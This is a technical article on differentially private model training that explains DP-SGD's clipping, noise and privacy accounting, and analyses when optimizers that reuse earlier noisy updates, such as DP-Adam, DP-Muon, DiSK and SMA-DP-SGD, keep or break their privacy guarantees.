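# Reusing earlier noisy updates in differentially private training: sensitivity and privacy accounting

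## Clipping, noise and privacy budgets in model training

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. A computation meets the limit by adding enough random noise to hide whether a given record was used. The standard method for training machine learning models this way is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) put DP-SGD into the form that most later work follows. At each of many small steps, DP-SGD takes a batch of training examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is a direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise the error on that example. It shortens the long gradients, sums all the gradients, adds Gaussian noise to the sum and moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the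 noisy sum.

Later training steps can reuse the noisy results of earlier ones. For instance, an optimizer can average them to smooth out the noise, or a training method can subtract an old result from the next gradient so that less remains to be measured. Whether this reuse consumes more of the privacy budget depends on where in the computation it happens.

### Neighbouring datasets and sensitivity

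Two datasets are neighbours if one of them contains a single record that the other lacks and they agree in everything else. In model training a record is usually one example, such as an image with its label. A randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

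The inequality must hold in both directions, since either dataset can be D. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including a record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. With ε = 5, it can multiply that probability by up to about 148.

In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) points out that δ covers two different kinds of failure: the protection may weaken gradually in rare cases, or it may vanish altogether with probability δ. A single pair (ε, δ) does not distinguish the two. The usual advice is therefore to set δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of records. At δ = 1/N, an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, even with ε = 0.

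To choose the amount of noise, one has to know how far a single record can move the exact answer. For a query f that returns a vector, the L2 sensitivity is the largest such movement in ordinary Euclidean length:

$$\Delta=\max_{D,\,D'\ \text{neighbours}}\|f(D)-f(D')\|_2 .$$

The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σΔ in every coordinate, where Δ is the sensitivity of f and σ is the noise multiplier. Only σ, the ratio of noise to sensitivity, matters for privacy, because scaling the query and the noise by the same factor does not change what an observer learns.

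(Some authors define neighbours differently. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, let neighbours differ by the replacement of one record with another. A replacement can take away one vector and put its opposite in its place, so the sensitivity of a sum doubles. Published privacy figures are comparable only if they rest on the same convention.)

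### Measuring the loss: μ-GDP and RDP

The Gaussian mechanism satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) guarantees, with δ > 0 for every finite ε. Any single (ε, δ) pair leaves out most of this curve. Two other measures describe the mechanism's privacy better.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) introduces μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, which measures how hard it is for an attacker to decide from an algorithm's output whether a particular person is in the data. The attacker can miss a person who is there or detect one who is not, and must trade one kind of error against the other. An algorithm is μ-GDP if this decision is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 or from one with mean μ and variance 1.

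For the Gaussian mechanism, the comparison is exact. The outputs on D and D′ follow normal distributions with the same covariance and means at most Δ apart. The distributions differ only along the line joining their means, so only the output's position along that line helps the attacker. Dividing this position by its standard deviation, σΔ, gives two unit-variance normals whose means differ by at most 1/σ. The mechanism is therefore μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ.

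Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%, and at μ = 6 to about 0.1%, which is no protection worth the name. (Pillutla and colleagues are kinder to μ = 1, and describe it as reasonably good.) A value of μ converts into the full curve of (ε, δ) pairs without loss:

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right),$$

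where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Mironov introduced, uses a family of distances between distributions instead of an attacker's test. For an order α > 1, the Rényi divergence of P from Q is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{\log J_\alpha}{\alpha-1},\qquad J_\alpha=\int P(x)^{\alpha}\,Q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx ,$$

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probability densities. The integral J_α is the expectation of the ratio P(x)/Q(x), raised to the power α, over draws of x from Q.

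An algorithm satisfies (α, τ)-RDP if this divergence is at most τ between its outputs on any two neighbours. Larger orders put more weight on the rare outputs that give a record away. For the Gaussian mechanism the bound is a straight line in α, namely τ = α/(2σ²). The attraction of RDP is bookkeeping: at each order, the costs of successive steps simply add up. At the end one converts the total back. Mironov shows that (α, τ)-RDP implies

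$$\left(\tau+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1},\ \delta\right)\text{-differential privacy}$$

for any δ between 0 and 1, and one is free to pick the order that gives the smallest result. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, tightened the conversion to

$$\varepsilon=\tau+\frac{\log\big(1/(\alpha\delta)\big)}{\alpha-1}+\log\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big).$$

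The reported ε depends on the formula used. For a single release with σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact μ-GDP formula gives ε ≈ 4.38, the tighter RDP conversion 4.73 and the original RDP conversion 5.30. All three are valid upper bounds for the same noise. A better conversion formula cannot close the gap completely, because RDP figures do not determine the attacker's trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, proved which conversion to a trade-off curve is the best possible, and so how much one can infer from RDP figures alone.

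A single (ε, δ) pair can be much more misleading. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined an image classifier that earlier researchers had trained with DP-SGD for 2,000 steps at σ = 9.4. An attacker who tolerates 10% false positives can correctly identify at most 61% of the training records. The model's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone guarantees only a limit of 99.95%. A single value of μ reproduced the whole trade-off curve to within 0.1%, while the (ε, δ) pair was off by 21.7% on the same scale.

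The privacy budget is a limit on the total privacy loss over the whole training run, whichever measure of loss a developer picks. Every step that accesses the data uses up some of the budget.

### One step of DP-SGD

The model's parameters at step t are θₜ, the number of records is N, and the intended batch size is L. Each step runs as follows.

1. Put each record into the batch Bₜ independently with probability q = L/N. This is Poisson subsampling, and it makes the actual batch size vary from step to step.
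2. For each record xᵢ in the batch, compute the gradient of its loss at θₜ. If the gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, shorten it to length C and keep its direction.
3. Add up the shortened gradients ḡₜ(xᵢ), which gives the clipped sum. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate and divide by L:

$$\tilde g_t=\frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_{x_i\in B_t}\bar g_t(x_i)+z_t\Big),\qquad z_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I).$$

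4. Move the model by a learning rate ηₜ: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ g̃ₜ.

A neural network's gradients have no natural maximum length, so without clipping the sensitivity would be infinite and no finite amount of noise could guarantee privacy. Clipping each record's gradient to length at most C ensures that adding or removing a record changes the sum by a vector of length at most C. The sensitivity is therefore C, and noise of standard deviation σC gives a noise multiplier of σ.

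Ordinary training often clips the average gradient to keep the optimizer stable, but this does little for privacy. *Lecture 4* of a course on private learning (Brown and Provan, 2026) illustrates why with clipping to the range 0 to 1. If each of n numbers is clipped before averaging, one record can move the result by at most 1/n, whereas if only the average is clipped, one extreme value can move the result from 0 to 1, however large n is. Per-example clipping is harder to implement because many software libraries do not readily expose the gradient of each example. Computing those gradients is also the slowest part of DP-SGD, according to the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023).

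Lowering C reduces the noise proportionally but distorts the gradients more, because clipping shortens the long ones and leaves the short ones unchanged. With C = 1, σ = 1 and L = 1,000, each coordinate of g̃ₜ carries noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001. In a model with a million parameters, however, the noise vector has a length of about 1, which is the maximum possible length of the average of the clipped gradients. Much of the interest in reusing earlier outputs comes from this high level of noise.

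The divisor L is a constant fixed in advance. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, also divide by the expected batch size, which makes the result an unbiased estimate of the average. They warn separately that if the privacy analysis relies on keeping the sample secret, a developer cannot release its actual size without protecting that number too, for example with noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the same recipe but divides by the actual batch size. This is harmless if all batches are the same size. Under Poisson subsampling, however, the noise scale then varies with the batch size, and an observer with a million noisy coordinates can estimate that scale rather well.

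### Why random batches help

A record that is not in the batch has no direct influence on the noisy sum. If q = 0.01, a given record is left out of a step 99 times out of 100, and the observer does not know which steps include it. Even an output that resembles Alice's gradient is weak evidence, because her record was probably not in that batch.

The gain is easy to calculate. Suppose a step is (ε, δ)-private for somebody who knows the batch. Let P₀ be the probability that the output falls in some set S when Alice is out of the batch, and P₁ the probability when she is in it, so that P₁ ≤ e^ε P₀ + δ. If the dataset does not contain Alice, the probability is P₀. If it does, the probability is a mixture of the two cases:

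$$(1-q)P_0+qP_1\;\le\;\big[1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big]P_0+q\delta .$$

The reverse comparison gives the same parameters. With ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the step's ε drops to about 0.017, and its δ shrinks a hundredfold. As a rule of thumb, when ε is small, both parameters are multiplied by q. Abadi and colleagues use this approximation.

This calculation assumes that each batch is sampled independently, as in Poisson subsampling. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) treats both schemes as canonical but notes that shuffling makes the batches depend on one another. This dependence can weaken the privacy guarantee considerably. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compared the schemes over one pass through the data in 10,000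 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Poisson subsampling gave ε below 1.96. Batches in a fixed, known order gave about 10.997, the same as a single Gaussian release at μ = 2, since each record enters exactly one batch. Shuffling gave more than 10.994, so randomizing the order barely improved the guarantee.

This happens because outputs from batches without Alice help reveal which batch she is in. With more noise, the figures are smaller but the gap persists. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson subsampling and above 0.26 for shuffling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also found substantial gaps over several passes. Developers who shuffle but report the Poisson figure, a common practice, may be severely understating the privacy loss.

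### The transcript

The transcript is the list of all noisy outputs released so far, g̃₁, …, g̃ₜ. The usual privacy analysis assumes that an observer sees all of it. Brown and Provan teach a version of the algorithm that returns the model after every step. This reveals the same information, because anyone who knows the starting point and the learning rates can recover each noisy update from two successive models, and can rebuild every model from the updates. The batches, the individual gradients and the noise stay hidden.

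This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Abadi and colleagues wanted protection against an adversary who knows the training procedure, can inspect the model's parameters and may control all the other records. A guarantee for the transcript also covers the finished model, because one can compute the model from the transcript without using the data again. An observer who sees only the finished model may learn much less, but that is harder to prove.

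Even the plainest version of DP-SGD is adaptive, in the sense that each query to the data depends on the transcript so far. At step t, DP-SGD computes gradients at the model θₜ, which depends on all the earlier noisy outputs. Suppose Alice's record enters only the third batch. Her gradient shifts the third update a little, which changes θ₄ and therefore slightly changes every other record's gradient from then on. Chua and colleagues make this dependence explicit by writing each query as a function that depends on the earlier outputs g̃₁, …, g̃ₜ₋₁ and is applied to each record in the new batch.

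The standard accounting nevertheless adds no further privacy loss for Alice from these indirect effects. It uses adaptive composition theorems, which add up the losses of steps whose queries may depend on earlier outputs, and it takes C as the sensitivity at every step, regardless of how training reached θₜ. In plain DP-SGD, earlier outputs affect the next query only by determining where the algorithm computes the gradients. What changes when a method also uses them, for instance, to set the clipping norm or as a term in the sum before adding noise?

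## Which kinds of reuse are free and which are new queries

The cost of reusing an earlier noisy output depends on whether the computation reads the training data again and, if it does, on where the old output enters. There are four cases:

1. Transforming an output after its release, for instance by averaging the last ten noisy gradients. This is free.
2. Letting it choose the next query, as plain DP-SGD does when it computes gradients at the updated model. The next query has its usual cost as long as its sensitivity has the same limit for every possible transcript.
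3. Adding it to the next query before the noise. The sum is a new query, and its cost depends on how far one record can move it with the transcript held fixed.
4. Combining it with unnoised state, which is data-dependent memory that no noise has covered. A record from an earlier batch can then still move the new query, even if the algorithm clips every current gradient.

### The post-processing theorem

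Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm. Let g be any function whose only inputs are M's output and random numbers independent of both the dataset D and M. Then g(M(D)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

For the proof, suppose first that g involves no randomness. Take any set S of final results, and let T be the set of outputs that g maps into S. For neighbours D and D′,

$$\Pr[g(M(D))\in S]=\Pr[M(D)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in T]+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(M(D'))\in S]+\delta .$$

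If g is random, the inequality holds for each fixed value of its random numbers, and averaging over those values preserves it.

The theorem also holds for μ-GDP and RDP. For μ-GDP, an attacker who has M's output can compute g from it, so receiving only g's result cannot make it easier to tell which of two neighboring datasets was used. For RDP, the Rényi divergence between two distributions cannot grow when both pass through the same function.

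In training, M's output is the whole transcript. The theorem covers every transformation of the transcript, but not a step that uses the data again, even if the transcript alone determines the query. Such a step needs its own sensitivity bound, and its privacy loss must be added to the rest using adaptive composition.

### Optimizers that only transform released gradients

Adam, the default optimizer for many deep networks, keeps two running averages for each parameter: one of the gradient and one of its square. DP-Adam computes both from noisy gradients:

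$$m_t=b_1m_{t-1}+(1-b_1)\tilde g_t,\qquad v_t=b_2v_{t-1}+(1-b_2)\tilde g_t^{\,2}.$$

Here b₁ and b₂ are fixed decay rates, and the square applies to each coordinate separately. Both averages start at zero, which biases them toward zero, so Adam rescales them to m̂ₜ and v̂ₜ. It then moves each parameter by −η m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + c), where η is the learning rate and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Momentum (the average m) and step scaling (the division by √v̂) use only the transcript, so DP-Adam has the same privacy guarantee as DP-SGD with the same sampling, clipping and noise.

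Muon is a more recent optimizer for weight matrices. It keeps a decaying sum of past gradient matrices and approximately orthogonalizes it, pushing its nonzero singular values towards 1 so that no single direction dominates the step. *DP-Muon* (Kim and Fan, 2026) makes this optimizer private with one noisy release per step. The release is the same as in DP-SGD, with each record's gradient clipped across all layers together. Momentum and orthogonalization are applied after the noise is added. Adam handles the parameters for which Muon is unsuitable, such as embeddings, and uses their coordinates from the same release, so splitting the parameters between two optimizers adds no query.

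The privacy proof needs both adaptive composition and post-processing. Kim and Fan first fix the earlier releases and all random numbers that do not depend on the data, which also fixes the current model. The clipped sum then has sensitivity C for every possible transcript, so adaptive composition can bound the total privacy loss over all steps. Everything that the two optimizers compute from the releases is post-processing and adds no privacy loss.

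Equal guarantees do not mean equal transcripts, since two optimizers move the model differently and soon compute gradients at different points.

### Earlier outputs that shape the next query

Adam's division by √v̂ can also take place before clipping. Li, Zaheer and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Adaptive Optimization with Delayed Preconditioners*, alternate between two phases. The first phase runs ordinary DP-SGD and averages s noisy gradients, which cuts the noise variance by a factor of s. The squared average is then used to update the preconditioner, which is the list of scales, one per parameter, by which the optimizer divides the gradient. The second phase divides each example's gradient by this preconditioner, clips the result to length C, sums the clipped gradients and adds noise.

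Here the post-processing theorem does not cover the rescaling, because old outputs change what the algorithm computes from the data. The privacy loss per step is still the same as in DP-SGD, because the algorithm clips after rescaling, which limits each record's contribution to a vector of length at most C.

The order of operations matters:

- Clip, add noise, then divide. The division is post-processing, but it amplifies the noise wherever the scale is small.
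- Divide, clip, then add noise. The privacy cost is the same, and the noise is no longer amplified. Li and colleagues found that this order works better.
- Clip, divide, then add noise of the original size. This breaks the guarantee. In a coordinate with a scale of 0.01, the division can stretch a clipped gradient from length C to 100C, which leaves an effective noise multiplier of σ/100.

Li and colleagues estimated the preconditioner from the DP-SGD releases, which avoided the extra privacy budget that a separate query to the raw gradients would have used. Training converged up to four times faster than with non-adaptive methods.

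DiSK, an optimizer based on the Kalman filter, is a harder case. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity by predicting its next value and correcting the prediction with a noisy measurement. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *DiSK*, apply it to the gradient. Let d be the model's last move, H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, ĝ the filtered gradient and κ the weight on the new measurement. The filter predicts that the gradient has changed by Hd, and computes

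$$\hat g_t=(1-\kappa)\big(\hat g_{t-1}+H_t d_{t-1}\big)+\kappa\,\tilde g_t .$$

The term Hd depends on the data. In the full version of the algorithm it enters after the noise, without clipping or noise of its own, so post-processing would not cover it. The simplified version, which is the one Zhang and colleagues analyse for privacy and call DiSK, approximates Hd by the difference between gradients at two nearby points. It moves that difference into the measurement. For each record x, it computes

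$$u_t(x)=a\,\nabla f(\theta_t+\gamma d_{t-1};x)+(1-a)\,\nabla f(\theta_t;x),\qquad a=\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa\gamma},$$

where f is the loss and γ sets the distance to the second point. DiSK clips this combination once, to length C, then averages over the batch and adds noise. The filter that remains, ĝₜ = (1 − κ)ĝₜ₋₁ + κg̃ₜ, reads only noisy releases.

The sensitivity of the sum is therefore C, although each record contributes two gradients. Clipping the two gradients separately before combining them would give a bound of (|a| + |1 − a|)C, which is about 1.86C for κ = 0.7 and γ = −1. Releasing the two gradients separately would mean two queries per step. Both θₜ and the second point, θₜ + γdₜ₋₁, depend on earlier outputs, and adaptive composition covers this dependence.

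For image classifiers trained from scratch at ε = 8, DiSK raised accuracy from 63% to 75% on CIFAR-10 and from 21% to 42% on CIFAR-100. Its extra gradient can double the computation.

Dm, Do and colleagues (2026), in *FIBER*, keep DiSK's two-point query and change the filter. They argue in a footnote that FIBER computes everything from the noisy gradients, so the result is private if the list of noisy gradients is private. This is true, but showing that the list is private also requires adaptive composition, because each query's second point depends on earlier entries in the list. Dm and colleagues also require a to lie between 0 and 1, partly because negative weights could disrupt the clipping. Privacy doesn't depend on this restriction, since the limit C applies after the combination, whatever the weights. A poor choice of a only makes clipping distort the gradients more.

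### What post-processing does not cover

Kim and Fan's privacy proof identifies several ways in which a developer can spend privacy without changing the optimizer:

- Publishing the noise draws. Anyone who has both the noisy gradient and its noise can subtract one from the other and recover the exact clipped average. The theorem allows g to use random numbers, but only ones independent of M, and the privacy noise is part of M.
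- Normalizing by a quantity that depends on the data. The proof keeps the divisor and the sampling probability the same for both neighbours. If a developer recomputes the divisor from the private dataset's size, adding Alice's record also changes the weight of everybody else's gradient. The same caution applies to rules for grouping records.
- Checking the model on sensitive validation data. Choosing a learning rate by its score on such data is a query to those data, and needs its own accounting.
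- Training repeatedly on the same data. Each candidate run accesses the data again, even if the developer picks the winner on public validation examples.

Papers normally report ε for one run, so repeated training is easy to overlook. Dm and colleagues, for example, tried 100 settings per optimizer for each task and privacy budget. This harms nobody on public benchmarks, but a hospital that ran the same search on patient records would have to account for all 100 runs or use a selection procedure with its own privacy proof.

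Free transformations can reduce this privacy loss indirectly, by reducing the need for tuning runs. In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) compared DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient and so moves every parameter by the same amount. With all other settings fixed, the loss that remains at the end of training grows like 1/ε² for DP-SGD and like 1/ε for DP-SignSGD, so halving ε roughly quadruples the first and doubles the second. Retuning the learning rate for each ε makes the two methods comparable in theory. But the best rate for DP-SGD is proportional to ε, while the best rate for DP-SignSGD barely changes, so a developer using DP-SignSGD has less need to retune when the privacy level changes. Of the adaptive methods, their theory covers only DP-SignSGD, but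 DP-Adam behaved similarly in their experiments.

### What free reuse does to accuracy

Post-processing preserves privacy, but it cannot remove the noise in the releases with certainty, so noise can still affect the optimizer's updates. Averaging reduces this noise. In a running average that gives weight κ to each new gradient, the noise variance settles at κ/(2 − κ) times that of a single release, or about 5% for κ = 0.1, a common setting for Adam's momentum. However, the average also contains old gradients computed at earlier models, and each noise draw affects many successive steps.

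Squaring causes a different problem. The noise in m averages out to zero, but squared noise is never negative. In expectation, v̂ therefore exceeds the average squared clipped gradient by the noise variance,

$$\Phi=\left(\frac{\sigma C}{L}\right)^2 .$$

*DP-AdamBC* (Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer, 2023) measured the effect on a text classifier with batch size L = 256, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.4. These settings give Φ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which was larger than most of the squared gradients.

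Without noise, Adam takes a step of about η in any coordinate with a steady gradient, however small. The bias Φ shrinks this step to η|g|/√(g² + Φ). A coordinate with g² = 10Φ gets 95% of the full step, while one with g² = Φ/10 gets 30%. (Tang and colleagues give about 10% for the smaller gradient, but their formula yields 30%.) If Φ is much larger than g² in every coordinate, Adam divides every coordinate by nearly the same number, and DP-Adam becomes DP-SGD with momentum. With matched learning rates, the two methods had almost identical training losses.

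Tang and colleagues propose correcting v̂ by subtracting Φ. This adds no privacy loss, because σ, C and L are public, and it raised accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points. But the subtraction removes only the average of the squared noise, so the corrected value can be negative.

In *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers*, Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta (2025) trained TinyBERT, a language model with about 4.4 million parameters, to fill in missing words in paper abstracts. After the subtraction, 45% to 50% of the coordinates were negative in most rounds. The optimizer has to replace these values with a small positive floor, and the floor that worked best was larger than Φ itself, which largely undid the correction for small gradients. The table gives the test losses, where lower is better. Adam without privacy reached 2.781.

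| Method | σ ≈ 0.134 | σ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| DP-SGD with momentum | 3.373 | 3.726 |
| DP-Adam | 3.251 | 3.697 |
| DP-Adam with Φ subtracted | 3.223 | 3.727 |
| Separate noisy releases of gradients and their squares | 3.433 | 3.823 |
| Scaling before clipping | 3.097 | 3.659 |

Releasing the squares separately removes the bias, but it is a new query. To stay within the same privacy budget, Ganesh and colleagues had to raise the noise multiplier for both releases by a factor of √2, and the method did worse than ordinary DP-Adam at both noise levels. Scaling before clipping did best at both levels. This approach resembles the delayed preconditioner, except that it updates the scales at every step and reverses the scaling after adding noise.

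Ganesh and colleagues also tested a perfect correction by computing v from the exact clipped gradients, which is not private. The losses were 3.251 and 3.697, the same as for DP-Adam, so bias in v cannot be the whole problem. Ordinary DP-Adam adds the same amount of noise to every coordinate, so scales computed from the exact gradients amplify the noise where gradients are small. Scaling before clipping makes the noise in each coordinate roughly proportional to the size of the gradients there.

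Kim and Fan found a similar bias in DP-Muon. Orthogonalization is nonlinear, so its average result on a noisy matrix differs from its result on the clean one. Their correction adds extra noise to the momentum matrix, measures how much the output changes, and extrapolates in the opposite direction. The extra noise is independent of the privacy noise, so publishing it would be harmless. When the noise is small, the correction reduces the bias from second to fourth order in the noise scale.

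The practical gain from bias correction was slight. Kim and Fan fine-tuned GPT-2 to write restaurant descriptions, using a single random seed. At ε ≈ 1, the test loss was 0.5707 for DP-Adam, 0.5715 for DP-Adam with Φ subtracted, 0.5673 for DP-Muon and 0.5667 for corrected DP-Muon. At ε ≈ 8, the losses were 0.5195, 0.5155, 0.5133 and 0.5128, in the same order. Switching from DP-Adam to DP-Muon lowered the loss more than correcting either optimizer's bias did, and subtracting Φ from Adam's second moment helped only at ε ≈ 8.

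Filtering the gradients first changes the right amount to subtract. FIBER's filter smooths the difference between each new noisy gradient and the previous estimate, then adds the result to that estimate. Dm and colleagues calculated that this multiplies the noise variance by

$$A(\omega)=\frac{2-\omega}{4-3\omega},$$

where ω is the weight on the newest difference. At their default of ω = 0.9, A is about 0.85, so subtracting the full Φ would overcorrect. For a vision model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, accuracy was 78.0% with DP-AdamW (a variant of DP-Adam), 85.4% with DiSK and 89.4% with FIBER. Much of the gain over DP-AdamW may come from the second gradient, which DiSK and FIBER both use. With the bias correction switched off, FIBER's filter still beat DiSK's at ε = 0.5, by 65.3% to 59.7%, but lost at ε = 8, by 73.2% to 74.9%.

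## Sensitivity with the earlier outputs held fixed

When a training method mixes an earlier noisy output into the next clipped sum, that output may make up most of the resulting query. The sensitivity bound depends on whether the earlier output can still differ between neighbouring datasets once the observer knows the transcript.

### Conditional sensitivity

Let h be the transcript before step t. Many queries that contain earlier outputs have the form

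$$r_t(D;h)=\beta\,s_t(D;h)+b_t(h),$$

where sₜ is the clipped sum, β is the mixing weight, between 0 and 1, and bₜ is the old part, for instance (1 − β) times the average of the last four releases. The clipped sum also depends on h, through the current model θₜ.

The conditional sensitivity is the furthest that one record can move the query while h stays the same:

$$\Delta_t=\sup_h\ \max_{D,\,D'\ \text{neighbours}}\ \|r_t(D;h)-r_t(D';h)\|_2 .$$

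To bound it, fix h and fix the random draw of the batch, so that a record found in both datasets is either in both batches or in neither. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
r_t(D;h)-r_t(D';h)&=\big[\beta s_t(D;h)+b_t(h)\big]-\big[\beta s_t(D';h)+b_t(h)\big]\\
&=\beta\big[s_t(D;h)-s_t(D';h)\big]+\big[b_t(h)-b_t(h)\big]\\
&=\beta\big[s_t(D;h)-s_t(D';h)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The old part cancels because it is the same vector on both sides. Since h also fixes θₜ, the two clipped sums differ only by the clipped gradient of the extra record, say Alice's, which has length at most C. Hence

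$$\Delta_t\le\beta C .$$

The length of b plays no part in this. It could be a thousand times C and the bound would be the same.

Partohaghighi and Marcia (2026) give this proof in *SMA-DP* for SMA-DP-SGD, an optimizer whose b is a weighted average of past noisy gradients. Their h must contain the releases for every layer of the network, even when the query concerns a single layer, because the gradient in one layer depends on the weights in all the others. They leave the randomness of the batch out of the sensitivity and include the benefit of subsampling when they compute the privacy loss of the step.

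### Why both datasets get the same transcript

The sensitivity analysis assumes a common h, even though training runs with and without Alice's record would almost never produce the same transcript.

But differential privacy doesn't compare two typical runs. It compares the probabilities of the *same* output under two datasets. Take any possible transcript o₁, …, o_T, and let p and p′ be its probability densities under D and D′. Both densities split into one factor per step:

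$$\frac{p(o_1,\dots,o_T)}{p'(o_1,\dots,o_T)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(o_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})}{p'(o_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})} .$$

The numerator and denominator of each factor are conditioned on the same earlier outputs, so the factor for step t measures what the new output adds for an observer who has already seen the earlier ones. Alice's effect on o₁ is counted in full, but only in the first factor. Gaussian noise can take any value, so any transcript is possible under either dataset, however unlikely, and the conditional densities always exist.

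A two-step example makes this concrete. Let β = 0.1, and let the old part be 0.9 times the previous release. Alice's record adds a vector of length C, in the same direction, to both clipped sums:

$$o_1=0.1\,s_1+z_1,\qquad o_2=0.1\,s_2+0.9\,o_1+z_2 .$$

On average, Alice's record shifts o₁ by 0.1C and o₂ by 0.19C. The shift in o₂ includes 0.09C carried over from o₁, while the bound of βC = 0.1C applies with o₁ held fixed. The observer has o₁ and can subtract 0.9o₁ from o₂, which leaves 0.1s₂ + z₂. This subtraction is reversible, so the second release gives the observer exactly as much information as a noisy copy of 0.1s₂, which Alice's record shifts by 0.1C.

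An observer who sees only o₂ cannot do the subtraction, so Alice's shift is 0.19C, but the noise is also larger because o₂ contains 0.9z₁ as well as z₂. The guarantee for the whole transcript covers this case, since discarding part of the transcript is post-processing.

### When the old part depends on more than the transcript

The cancellation requires b to be a function of h alone. In practice, this means an outsider with only the transcript and the public settings could compute b. Such an outsider can average past releases, rebuild the current model from a public starting point, compute any statistic of its weights, or measure the angle between two past releases. They cannot compute the training loss on the current batch, the share of gradients the algorithm clipped, or any gradient before noise. If b depends on any of these, the bound of βC no longer follows.

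SMA-DP-SGD passes the check, although its memory is complicated. The memory's decay rate in each layer depends on the eigenvalues of that layer's weight matrix, which the transcript determines. A gate, which is a factor between 0 and 1, scales the memory down when it conflicts with the recent trend. Both the memory and the trend are averages of noisy releases.

Partohaghighi and Marcia warn that a gate based on the current clipped sum would break their proof. For example, suppose a method adds its memory only if it points the same way as the current clipped sum. Let β = 0.9, and let the memory have length 100C in direction u. Without Alice's record, the clipped sum is 0.5C in direction u, so the gate is open and the query is 0.45C + 10C = 10.45C. Alice's gradient has length C and points the opposite way, so with her record the clipped sum is −0.5C, the gate closes, and the query is −0.45C.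 Her record changes the query by 10.9C, about twelve times the supposed limit of 0.9C.

Every gradient in this example is clipped, but a small change in the clipped sum switches a long vector on or off. A developer could limit this jump by first shortening the memory to some length K, which bounds the sensitivity by βC + (1 − β)K. When K = C, the bound is C, the sensitivity of plain DP-SGD, so the smaller weight on the current gradients no longer reduces the sensitivity. Comparing the memory with earlier releases instead avoids the jump.

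### Momentum on raw gradients

A more ordinary mistake is to keep the momentum of a standard optimizer and add noise only to what leaves the optimizer:

$$r_t=\beta s_t+(1-\beta)r_{t-1},\qquad \text{release } r_t+z_t .$$

The memory rₜ₋₁ holds raw clipped sums and differs from the previous release only by the noise zₜ₋₁, which the observer does not know. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous release from the new one now leaves behind 0.9 times the old noise, so the observer does better to leave the new release unchanged, with Alice's old contributions still in it.

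Her influence follows a simple recursion. If Δₜ is the furthest that her record can move rₜ with the transcript fixed, then

$$\Delta_t\le\beta C+(1-\beta)\Delta_{t-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_t\le C\big(1-(1-\beta)^{t+1}\big),$$

counting steps from 0. The bound is exact if her record is in every batch and always contributes a vector of length C in the same direction. With β = 0.1, her influence is 0.1C on the first release, 0.19C on the second and 0.65C on the tenth. It approaches C, ten times βC.

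Let σ = 1, so the noise has standard deviation C in every coordinate. Each release then has a μ equal to Alice's influence divided by C. For Gaussian releases like these, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squares:

$$\mu=\sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{9}\big(1-0.9^{\,t+1}\big)^2}\approx1.42 .$$

Using βC as the sensitivity would give √(10 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.32 instead. The table gives both figures for longer and shorter runs, along with the error rates of an attacker who balances false positives against misses.

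| Releases | μ from the wrong bound βC | Actual μ | Attacker's error rates, wrong bound | Attacker's error rates, actual |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 48% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.42 | 44% | 24% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 9.29 | 31% | below 0.001% |

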